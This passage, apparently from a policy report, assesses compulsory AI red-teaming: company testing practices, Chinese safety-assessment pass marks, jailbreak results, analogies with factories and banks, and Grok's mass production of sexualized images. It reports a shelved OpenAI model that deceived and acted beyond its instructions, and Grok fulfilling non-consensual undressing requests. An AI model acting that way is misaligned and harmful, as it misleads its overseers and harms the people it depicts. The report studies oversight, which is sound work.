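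A company that scored zero may have skipped the tests or run them and published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments involved public reporting, so a company could keep its promise to red-team without telling anyone. A company could also earn a point by describing a test that was not very thorough. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) is good evidence that at least one large company tests extensively, but it also acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red-teaming works.

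The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% across all indicators, and the next eight averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices simply fitted the promises better. Comparing signatories of the EU's Code of Practice with companies that refused to sign would raise the same problem.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a newer assessment, is also an attempt to measure the quality of testing. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. In risk assessment, which includes internal and external testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Meta received a D+, xAI a D−, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each an F. This part of the index mostly concerns dangerous capabilities, so xAI's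 grade doesn't show how thoroughly the company tests Grok for fake nudes.

Disclosure probably affects these grades too. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places overall. Their answers may have raised their grades, or companies that test more may be more willing to answer. The institute is also not neutral, since it campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology and publishes the index partly to create "reputational pressure" on companies.

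The index contains some evidence that laws affect what companies publish. As European and American deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks. But the reviewers found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. xAI had no procedure linking a breach of a risk threshold to a decision about release.

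Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A law that requires a company to publish and follow a framework does little good if the company can rewrite it when a limit becomes inconvenient.

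### Inside the testing teams

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. They worked at technology companies, outside testing firms or universities, or on government projects. The interviews covered their daily routines, what they tested for and what happened after they found something.

Red-teaming usually came late in development. Eleven interviewees said testing began after the software had been built, and four said it took place just before release. By then, the company has already paid for the design and may have announced a launch date. It can still easily block a few more words, but changing how the system works could delay the product by months.

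One tester's team attacked a weather-forecasting product and made it produce false disaster reports. Managers at first thought these might make amusing publicity. The team then got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied data to the AI. The defenders could not fix the weakness, and the furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

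Other findings led to repairs, or at least to requests for them. A tester at a technology company described writing up the results of each simulated attack and sending suggestions to the departments concerned. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up told developers where the faults were and how to fix them. Her app had at first fallen short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the team under considerable pressure. An outside reviewer can make a finding harder to ignore, because the company can't launch the product until it has dealt with the problem.

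But an outside authority can also narrow the test. An outside expert testing a Chinese government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list to check automatically generated comments and discussed only the assigned words. Tests based on word lists can miss a threat written in ordinary language.

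An engineer at an e-commerce company said that it aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry. Safety violations were so common, she explained, that regulators were unlikely to single out her company unless it was the worst. She also believed that the safest company would give its customers a worse experience. This reasoning is a serious problem for a process duty enforced by occasional inspections, because a company that only needs to avoid standing out has little reason to look for faults that its competitors also ignore.

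Familiarity with a product could also narrow testing. One interviewee said testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to attack it in predictable ways. Another had been told to avoid attacks already described online, on the assumption that the engineers had fixed those weaknesses. This was risky because fixed weaknesses can return.

Ren and colleagues want companies to involve red-teamers from the design stage, when changes are cheaper, and to learn more from users. Few of the people they interviewed used research on users to decide what counted as harm, and the interviewees gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also criticizes companies for working too narrowly, arguing that most AI red-teaming looks for technical flaws in models and neglects other parts of the exercise.

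The interviews show that these problems occur but not how common they are. The interviewees, recruited through social networks and personal referrals, were 26 years old on average, and more than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience. The managers who rejected findings might describe the same disputes differently. China's content rules also differ greatly from those in Europe or America, although launch dates and the cost of late changes put pressure on companies everywhere.

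### Whether findings stop a release

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and examined what companies did with their results. Five were company tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold a model. The organizers published specific examples of failures from only three. They proposed fixes but often left out the details when the model was publicly available, so outsiders could seldom tell whether a fix had worked. Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company cites having run a test as proof of safety. They argued that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every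 risk "verge[s] on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

They also doubted that the people who run the tests could stop a bad release. An internal team may never recommend withholding a model because its employer wants to sell it, while outsiders may be more willing to recommend it but usually have no power to enforce it. Many of the weaknesses that academics reported to companies persisted. In one exception, researchers showed that ChatGPT could reveal its training data, and OpenAI changed it, but only once they had published the finding, 90 days after notifying the company.

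This is a good argument against accepting a completed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one against testing. In every exercise, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Six cases from public reports also can't show how often tests stop a launch. Companies have more reason to report on testing a model they are selling than one they abandoned, so a search for public reports would tend to miss cancelled models.

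In one such cancellation, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Internal testing had revealed the problems.

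A company can therefore act on its own tests even when that means giving up a major product. But OpenAI set the standard itself, and outsiders can't check how far the model fell short. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so other companies may have shelved models without outsiders knowing. The decision also needed the support of OpenAI's leaders. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had urged the company to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers.

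The decision to shelve the model is also weak evidence of what companies would do with a model that makes sexual images. A company has a commercial reason to withhold a model that deceives its users and exceeds their instructions, because it is a bad product for paying customers. That reason is weaker for a model that makes fake nudes, which mostly harm people who aren't customers. A law could do more to change companies' decisions about fake nudes, but the Astra case can't show whether it would.

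### Paying testers to find failures

When a company runs its own test, it chooses the testers, decides how hard they look and selects which results to publish. Using outside testers doesn't remove this conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them, because testers who want another contract have some reason not to be too critical. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can choose and pay their outside testers.

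In April 2024, before experts had drafted the Code, economists at ZEW, a German research institute, proposed a different arrangement. Rehse, Valet and Walter, in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, suggested dividing the work among four parties:

- The developer supplies the model and pays for the test.
- An independent organizer recruits the other participants and gives them access to the model.
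- Red-teamers try to produce harmful outputs.
- Validators check whether each output is harmful, and how seriously.

The test would aim to measure how much money or skill someone needs to make the model misbehave in a particular use, such as answering medical questions. A regulator could then decide whether misuse was difficult enough. Red-teamers would earn more for more harmful outputs and for newer kinds of attack or failure. In Anthropic's 2022 study, by contrast, most crowdworkers earned a fixed fee and rated their own success.

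Rehse and colleagues compare the payment to a financial audit, for which a company pays an outside firm. Because each successful attack would add to the bill, developers would have a reason to find and fix weaknesses beforehand. If red-teamers earned €500 for each new weakness and €5,000 for each serious one, a product with 36 ordinary weaknesses and four serious ones would cost its developer €38,000 in rewards. Fixing half of each kind before the test would save €19,000.

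That sum would matter to a photo-editing company with 20 employees but hardly to OpenAI. To change big developers' behaviour, the rewards would have to be much larger or the results public. The fee could also be a barrier to entry for small companies, and Rehse and colleagues suggest helping them with cheap capital or special funding.

As in auditing, if developers can choose their organizer, one with a reputation for strict tests may lose customers to a lenient one. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning organizers itself. It would also need to set the scope of the test, since a developer could otherwise lower its bill by defining the product's use so narrowly that most of the embarrassing requests fell outside it.

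Paying for novelty might create other problems. Red-teamers could split one weakness into several small discoveries, and validators would then have to decide whether a reworded prompt is new. Red-teamers would earn little by rechecking old weaknesses, so the organizer would have to pay separately for tests of whether repairs had worked. If the rewards were too low, skilled attackers might stay away, making a weak product look hard to defeat. The ZEW proposal doesn't specify the size of the rewards and reports no trial of the scheme.

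An open market of this kind also couldn't test for CSAM, because the higher payments for severe harm would encourage people to create illegal images.

### The cost to testers

Paying more for worse outputs would also encourage testers to spend more time with disturbing material. Ren and colleagues found that most of their interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said his company gave some guidance in meetings but left him responsible for his own mental health. Co-workers tried to support one another, and some felt guilty about exposing others to harmful content.

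Images and video were especially hard on people who had to label large numbers of them. One interviewee called this repetitive work mentally exhausting and potentially harmful to health. Automated tools could spare people some of this work, but somebody first has to label harmful images to train the tools. Eleven of the red-teamers had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on the available tools, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

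The burden often fell on people with little power to refuse it. A government project assigned six junior red-teamers to face 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At the e-commerce company, men originally did most of the work on AI-generated pornography. Some complained that it affected their health or their sex lives, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

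This arrangement probably makes the tests worse as well. Exhausted testers may avoid the most disturbing material or leave just as they become skilled, and an intern cannot easily insist that a senior engineer delay a launch. Employers could limit the time people spend on such material and pay for counselling, regardless of what the testers find. The wellbeing conditions planned for Britain's authorized testers would not protect a contractor who labels lawful pornography to train a company's filter.

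## Where testing is already compulsory: China and older industries

China has required safety assessments of public AI services since August 2023, three years before the European Commission could enforce the EU's testing duty. Its rules cover political content at least as thoroughly as the harms that worry lawmakers elsewhere, so their results should be interpreted with caution. Older rules for factories and banks help show whether forcing companies to look for their own weaknesses can work at all.

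### What a Chinese provider must do before launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company or university that uses a model only internally is exempt. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. They must also respect other people's likeness, reputation and privacy. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

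Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that providers make two filings. They file the algorithm with the national office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. A provider that breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem can lose the right to offer the service.

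Scholars disagree about how strict the filing is. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two of them. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies now merely register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators have treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The Decoder reports that an employee of a Hangzhou company described months of tests and trial and error, which fits Sheehan's account better. Pascale Davies (2024) reported in *Communist AI?*, for Euronews, that officials also question the models themselves, including about President Xi Jinping.

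By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to a public notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 products had used a lighter procedure for applications that rely on an already filed model. The notice doesn't include the number of rejected services or any test scores, so outsiders can't tell how often the process keeps an unsafe product off the market.

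### The pass marks

The numbers come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards; the Interim Measures contain none. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the main figures. The newer text is formally a recommended standard, but it is meant to support filing and testing. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which all offer their own models, helped draft it.

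Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, from subversion to violence and pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to health, unauthorized use of a likeness and invasion of privacy;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services, such as medical advice.

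None of the 31 categories is specific to CSAM or non-consensual intimate material. A fake nude could count as obscenity, misuse of a likeness or a breach of privacy. The 2024 document tells providers to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but no category names them.

Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every risk, every language the service supports and every medium it generates. They also need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second tests for over-refusal on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age and health.

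### How one service would pass

Suppose a company wants to launch a text-only chatbot. It randomly samples its training data and question banks, and gets the results in the last column.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 3,880 (97%) |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 98.5% |
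| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks | 930 (93%) |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks | 945 (94.5%) |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 (96%) |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 12 (4%) |

The chatbot passes every test, although 70 of the 1,000 answers that people checked contained a forbidden risk. Customers might see fewer such answers, because the 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter changes or blocks it. Testing raw output is sensible because it stops a company from leaving a bad model as it is and relying on a list of banned words, but it also means that the score doesn't measure how often the finished product fails.

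A pass is also weak evidence that a chatbot is safe on any single harm. The standard requires only 50 of the 2,000 questions to cover violence, obscenity and pornography together, so a random half of the bank would contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 points, and it can lose ten and still pass. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions concern this category, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A chatbot could answer all 12 and still pass, because it is allowed to answer 15 questions that it should have refused.

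The company writes its own questions, within the limits on numbers and subjects. Under the 2024 document it may also do the assessment itself, if its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal affairs sign the report. It can report that it has missed a requirement if it explains what it has done so far and how it plans to comply, and the regulator then decides whether that is good enough. The pass marks don't require testing by an attacker who rewords a request after each refusal. China has therefore made a fixed test compulsory, which is only a small part of what researchers usually mean by red-teaming.

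### Political questions

The clearest results concern politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, using 100 separate conversations for most models. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

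The gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions about China. All the models refused less often in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less than the three that came later. This is a rough before-and-after comparison, and Pan and Xu warn against treating it as proof that the rules caused the difference. One early model is a very small sample, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. But they also found that Chinese regulators had intervened directly. During a 2025 campaign, the CAC reported that companies had adjusted their products to block political and pornographic content more accurately.

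Companies seem to design their chatbots to meet the mandate. The Decoder reported that a laboratory at Fudan University gave a chatbot from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not design for these rules, scored 7.1%.

Some of this compliance makes the answers less accurate. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies to the 145 questions were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that part of the study. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. False and harmful information is itself one of the 31 risks, so an answer that avoids one forbidden category can fall into another.

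A model can probably refuse a third of political questions and still meet a 5% limit on over-refusal, because the limit applies only to the questions in the test bank. Pan and Xu took their questions from subjects that Chinese censors had suppressed or that a human rights group had covered, while a company choosing its own can ask about less sensitive subjects, such as dynasties and festivals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that, on a much broader set of social issues, DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%.

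Counting refusals can also miss cases where a model deflects or gives only qualified help instead. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) kept a request the same and changed the country it concerned. Naming China raised the refusal rate by about 62 percentage points in Chinese models and 23 in American ones. When the requests were in Chinese, however, deflections and qualified help made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers, compared with 2% in English.

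Training data further complicates the comparison. Companies everywhere train on text that includes Chinese state media, and Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that this affects American models too. Refusals also aren't always censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that some refusals came from models that didn't recognize the politician. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often in Arabic, which Chinese regulation doesn't obviously explain.

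### Dangerous and abusive requests

Early tests of other harms produced very different results. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 model blocked none of the harmful prompts in a test by the technology company Cisco in early 2025. The topics included cybercrime, dangerous chemicals, misinformation and harassment. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26% of the prompts.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, tested three DeepSeek models that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. DeepSeek was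 thus able to release models that were easy to jailbreak even though it was subject to China's rules.

By 2026 at least one Chinese company was doing better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the company's open-weight model on 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It also answered fewer sensitive questions about biology than other Chinese models, though still many more than American ones. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws.

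Training on a bank of blatant questions might produce roughly this pattern. The Chinese standard calls for refusing requests that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously seek illegal content, and for answering everything else. A hacking task with no stated bad purpose may not register as obviously harmful. This explanation is only a guess. Z.ai sells to customers outside China and could have improved its safeguards for them, and hacking has no category of its own among the 31 risks.

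CAISI's test method exaggerates the weakness of Chinese services. It downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai models and ran them on its own servers, but tested the closed American models as customers receive them, including any filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the DeepSeek results describe the base systems rather than the company's own service. Hosted and downloadable versions can differ greatly, as they did for Alibaba's image editor. Chinese law regulates the service, so a test of a downloaded model can miss part of what the law achieved, though it does measure what a foreign user of the open model gets.

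CAISI is not a neutral tester either. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary responded to the DeepSeek results by declaring that "American AI dominates". CAISI acknowledged that its measurements had methodological limitations, according to MeriTalk. But Chinese testers have found problems too. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

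The mandate probably made Chinese models more restrictive about politics, the subject that regulators examine most closely. There is little sign that it protected against weapons or hacking requests in its first two years, and the later improvement has several possible causes. Its effect on sexual images and abusive messages is largely unknown. Alibaba's hosted editor did much better on sexual pictures than on most other categories, as one would expect under a law that forbids obscenity, but so did American editors without such a law.

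Researchers could run a fairer experiment by sending the same requests, in Chinese and English, to a company's service in China, its service abroad and the downloaded model. If only the service in China refused a kind of request, the law would be the most likely reason. Researchers could then compare harms on the official list with harms not on it.

### Factories that had to make plans

Some American states began requiring factories to look for their own faults more than thirty years ago. Fourteen states, including Massachusetts and New Jersey, passed laws requiring plants that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to study their production, identify where the chemicals went and draw up a plan to use or release less. Most of these laws didn't require a plant to carry out its plan, so they come closer than most regulation to a pure process duty.

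In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear tested whether the planning laws reduced pollution. She followed about 31,000 plants over time using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants have to report their releases. Because states adopted the laws in different years and most never did, she could compare changes in releases at plants that became subject to a planning law with changes at plants elsewhere. A national trend, such as cleaner technology or a recession, would affect both groups and largely cancel out.

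Plants under a planning law cut their releases by roughly 30% more than they would have without one. They were also more likely to report changes that prevented pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years after a state passed its law, and then Bennear could no longer detect it. The easiest improvements may have run out, or managers may have begun to treat the plan as paperwork.

This is better evidence than any available for AI mandates, but it has limits. States that chose to pass these laws may have differed from the others in ways that also encouraged cleaner production. Massachusetts gave its factories technical advice as well, so planning may not explain all of the reduction there. Plants also drop out of the register when they fall below a reporting threshold, and in later work on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that this could account for as much as 40% of the state's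 apparent reduction.

The study shows that a duty to examine one's own operations can achieve something even when the law sets no limit on the result. Whether the finding carries over to image generators depends on why the plants acted. A factory pays for its chemicals and for disposing of its waste, so a manager who has to measure the losses may discover a way to save money. A provider that discovers its generator makes fake nudes saves no money by blocking them and may lose customers, so it needs more outside pressure to act on what it finds. The effect at the plants also faded, so the first two or three years of a testing law may be a poor guide to how well it works.

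### Compulsory attacks on banks

Financial regulators require something closer to red-teaming. In 2014 the Bank of England started CBEST, a scheme in which hired attackers try to break into the live systems of important financial companies. The European Union made similar tests compulsory through its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Companies that financial authorities select must normally undergo a test at least every three years.

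Specialists first study who might attack the company and how. A red team then imitates those attackers for at least 12 weeks, while only a few people at the company know that the attack is a test. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the company must give the authority a plan for fixing the problems they found. A company may sometimes use its own staff as attackers, but it must hire outsiders for at least every third test. The largest banks must always hire outsiders.

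These tests find real weaknesses. The Bank of England publishes anonymous summaries of CBEST results, which report the same faults year after year: poor control over who can use which system, weak passwords, badly configured or outdated software, and employees who fall for deceptive messages. Because these faults recur across different banks, they show that the tests are still needed, but they don't show that any individual bank failed to make its repairs.

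It is much less clear whether compulsory test attacks reduce successful break-ins. There seems to be no public study of banks comparable to Bennear's study of factories. Regulators test the most important institutions, which are also the most attractive targets, so a simple comparison with untested companies would be misleading. Serious break-ins are also rare, and banks keep the detailed test reports secret because the details would help real attackers.

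The arrangement is still a useful model for AI law because it leaves some decisions to the supervisor that AI providers make for themselves. The supervisor approves the scope of the test and sees the repair plan, whereas a Chinese provider writes its own test questions and a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice chooses its own evaluators. Banks also have a motive to find weaknesses that many AI companies lack, because the bank itself loses money and customers after a break-in.

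### Counting what gets out

Bennear could measure an effect because every large plant nationwide had to report its releases, whether or not its state had a planning law. Many plants estimated their figures, but an inspector could in principle check them with a meter in the chimney. Banks often notice thefts, though they may miss an intruder who stays hidden.

AI outputs are mostly private. A person can make a fake nude on a provider's server and never show it to anyone, or make it on their own computer, where no company keeps a record. Providers could count harmful outputs in a random sample of real requests, with an auditor to check the count, but they would need a very large sample. If one picture in 100,000 were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Finding 30 harmful pictures would take a sample of about three million. Software would have to do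 most of the sorting, and its false alarms would far outnumber the harmful pictures. The count would intrude on the privacy of millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and it would miss everything made at home on open-weight models.

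## Image generators before and after regulators acted

Grok was a partial exception to this secrecy in early 2026. Its developer, xAI, is in the same corporate group as the social network X, where Grok's account posted its pictures publicly. Outsiders could therefore count them before and after X restricted the feature. Researchers have much less data on nudification services, mainly visit estimates and the results of a few test uploads.

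### Eleven days on X

In August 2025, xAI launched a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that generated adult content, including full nudity. On X, people could also reply to somebody's photograph and ask the Grok account to change it. Requests to undress people grew throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Late that month Elon Musk, who controls both companies, announced a one-click way to edit any picture on X, and on 31 December he posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

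Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that the account produced 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days, about 14 times as many.

*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, gives the best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexualized. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as realistic sexualized images of people. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about three million in eleven days. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which suggests about 23,000 overall.

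If the tool made no mistakes, a sample this large would make the estimate of three million accurate to within about 30,000. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 pictures, with a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. But the Center's definition affects the totals far more than sampling error does. It counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and did not examine the prompts or the original photographs. The three million therefore includes an unknown number of pictures that show invented or consenting people, or that were already sexual before they were edited. Many of the remaining pictures would fall outside the EU's ban, which generally doesn't cover swimwear.

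Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on X, so it was not a neutral source, but other counts were on a similar scale. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center's figure, which uses a broader definition, is about 11,400 an hour.

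AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, without circumventing anything. A tester who typed one before launch would have found the fault, so xAI either didn't run that test or launched the feature anyway.

### What changed in the public posts

X limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January (Conger and colleagues give the date as 8 January). On 14 January it announced that nobody would be able to use the account to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

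AI Forensics came closest to a before-and-after test. Of the 20,000 images it sampled from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

The limit to subscribers probably doesn't explain that fall by itself. Verified users, who could still generate images, had made 22% of them before the change. If they had kept requesting the same things as everyone else, the number of images would have dropped by 78%, but about half would still have shown people in minimal attire. Either X had already changed what Grok would produce before announcing the second restriction, or subscribers had begun to ask for different things. If subscribers made no more images than before, the limit and this other change together would have cut the number of minimal-attire images by about 96%.

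There was no comparison group, so some of the fall may be due to a craze fading or to users' fear of prosecution. Musk had warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. But the share fell by more than 80% in about two weeks, and new safeguards are the most plausible main cause.

The only large scholarly measurement began five weeks after the second restriction. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, researchers at Delft University of Technology used ten research accounts to collect two million public conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after X refused their request for data under the EU's Digital Services Act. A model flagged 2,643 of the roughly 50,000 conversations with a Grok image, and one person checked all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, which gives the study's rate of about 3%.

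| Dates | Measured by | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| 29 December–8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Realistic sexualized images, including swimwear | 65% |
| 1–7 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
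| 19 February–27 March | Delft researchers | Conversations with an explicit request that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

Only the two AI Forensics figures are directly comparable. The 3% shows that the abuse continued, but not that there was further improvement after mid-January, because the Delft team counted something narrower and had no data from before the restrictions. The daily share fluctuated, mostly in the low single digits, and once rose slightly above 6%.

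The kinds of request suggest that X may have blocked only bikinis, which had made headlines, and not similar clothing. Swimwear appeared in only 5.2% of the confirmed cases, while 54.1% involved some other or broader change to a sexualized outfit. Conger and colleagues had noticed in January that Grok largely did not fulfill requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes.

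Better account monitoring would also have helped. Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 56.2% of the cases. Nine users made about a fifth of them. Banning each user after their first case in the sample would have prevented about 45% of the cases, assuming that nobody opened a new account. X was in a good position to do this, since it had limited the feature to paying customers.

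### The private chatbot and the app

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* describes tests of the Grok chatbot rather than its public account. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain submitted photographs of themselves and one another in which they were clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January.

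Both rounds came after the curbs, so the fall from 82% to 67% is not a before-and-after comparison. The first round began on the day X announced its second restriction, when the limit to subscribers was already in place. The announcement also concerned public posts, while the reporters were using the chatbot in private.

The fall could easily be due to chance. If Grok's true rate had been the same in both rounds, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten (z = 1.64, p ≈ 0.10). The results are compatible with anything from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of three. This range is probably too narrow, because the same few people wrote the prompts and some prompts followed on from others. The Independent notes that Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed the model or its policies, or whether the difference was random.

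A refusal rate based on failed prompts would also overstate how often Grok flagged a request as inappropriate. It did so for only seven of the 24 prompts that failed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In other cases it returned an error or no answer, or generated an image of a different person. In 31 of the 45 first-round prompts that succeeded, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable.

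The comparison with other companies is much more informative. Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Their makers operated under the same American and British laws as xAI, so the law can't explain the difference. These companies chose to block such requests, which shows that blocking them was feasible. However, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Gemini rejected one request in a later test but eventually drew a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

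Grok's separate app and website produced far more explicit material than the public account. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it depicted politicians or people who might have been minors, and the group passed these images to the French authorities. The conversations that outsiders can obtain may not be typical, so this isn't a failure rate for private use. But people who could no longer get a picture on X could use another tool from the same company, and nobody has published a count of how many did.

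### Investigations and court orders

Governments reacted quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok on 8 January. Ofcom began a formal investigation in Britain on 12 January, while Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and the Commission opened a formal one on 26 January.

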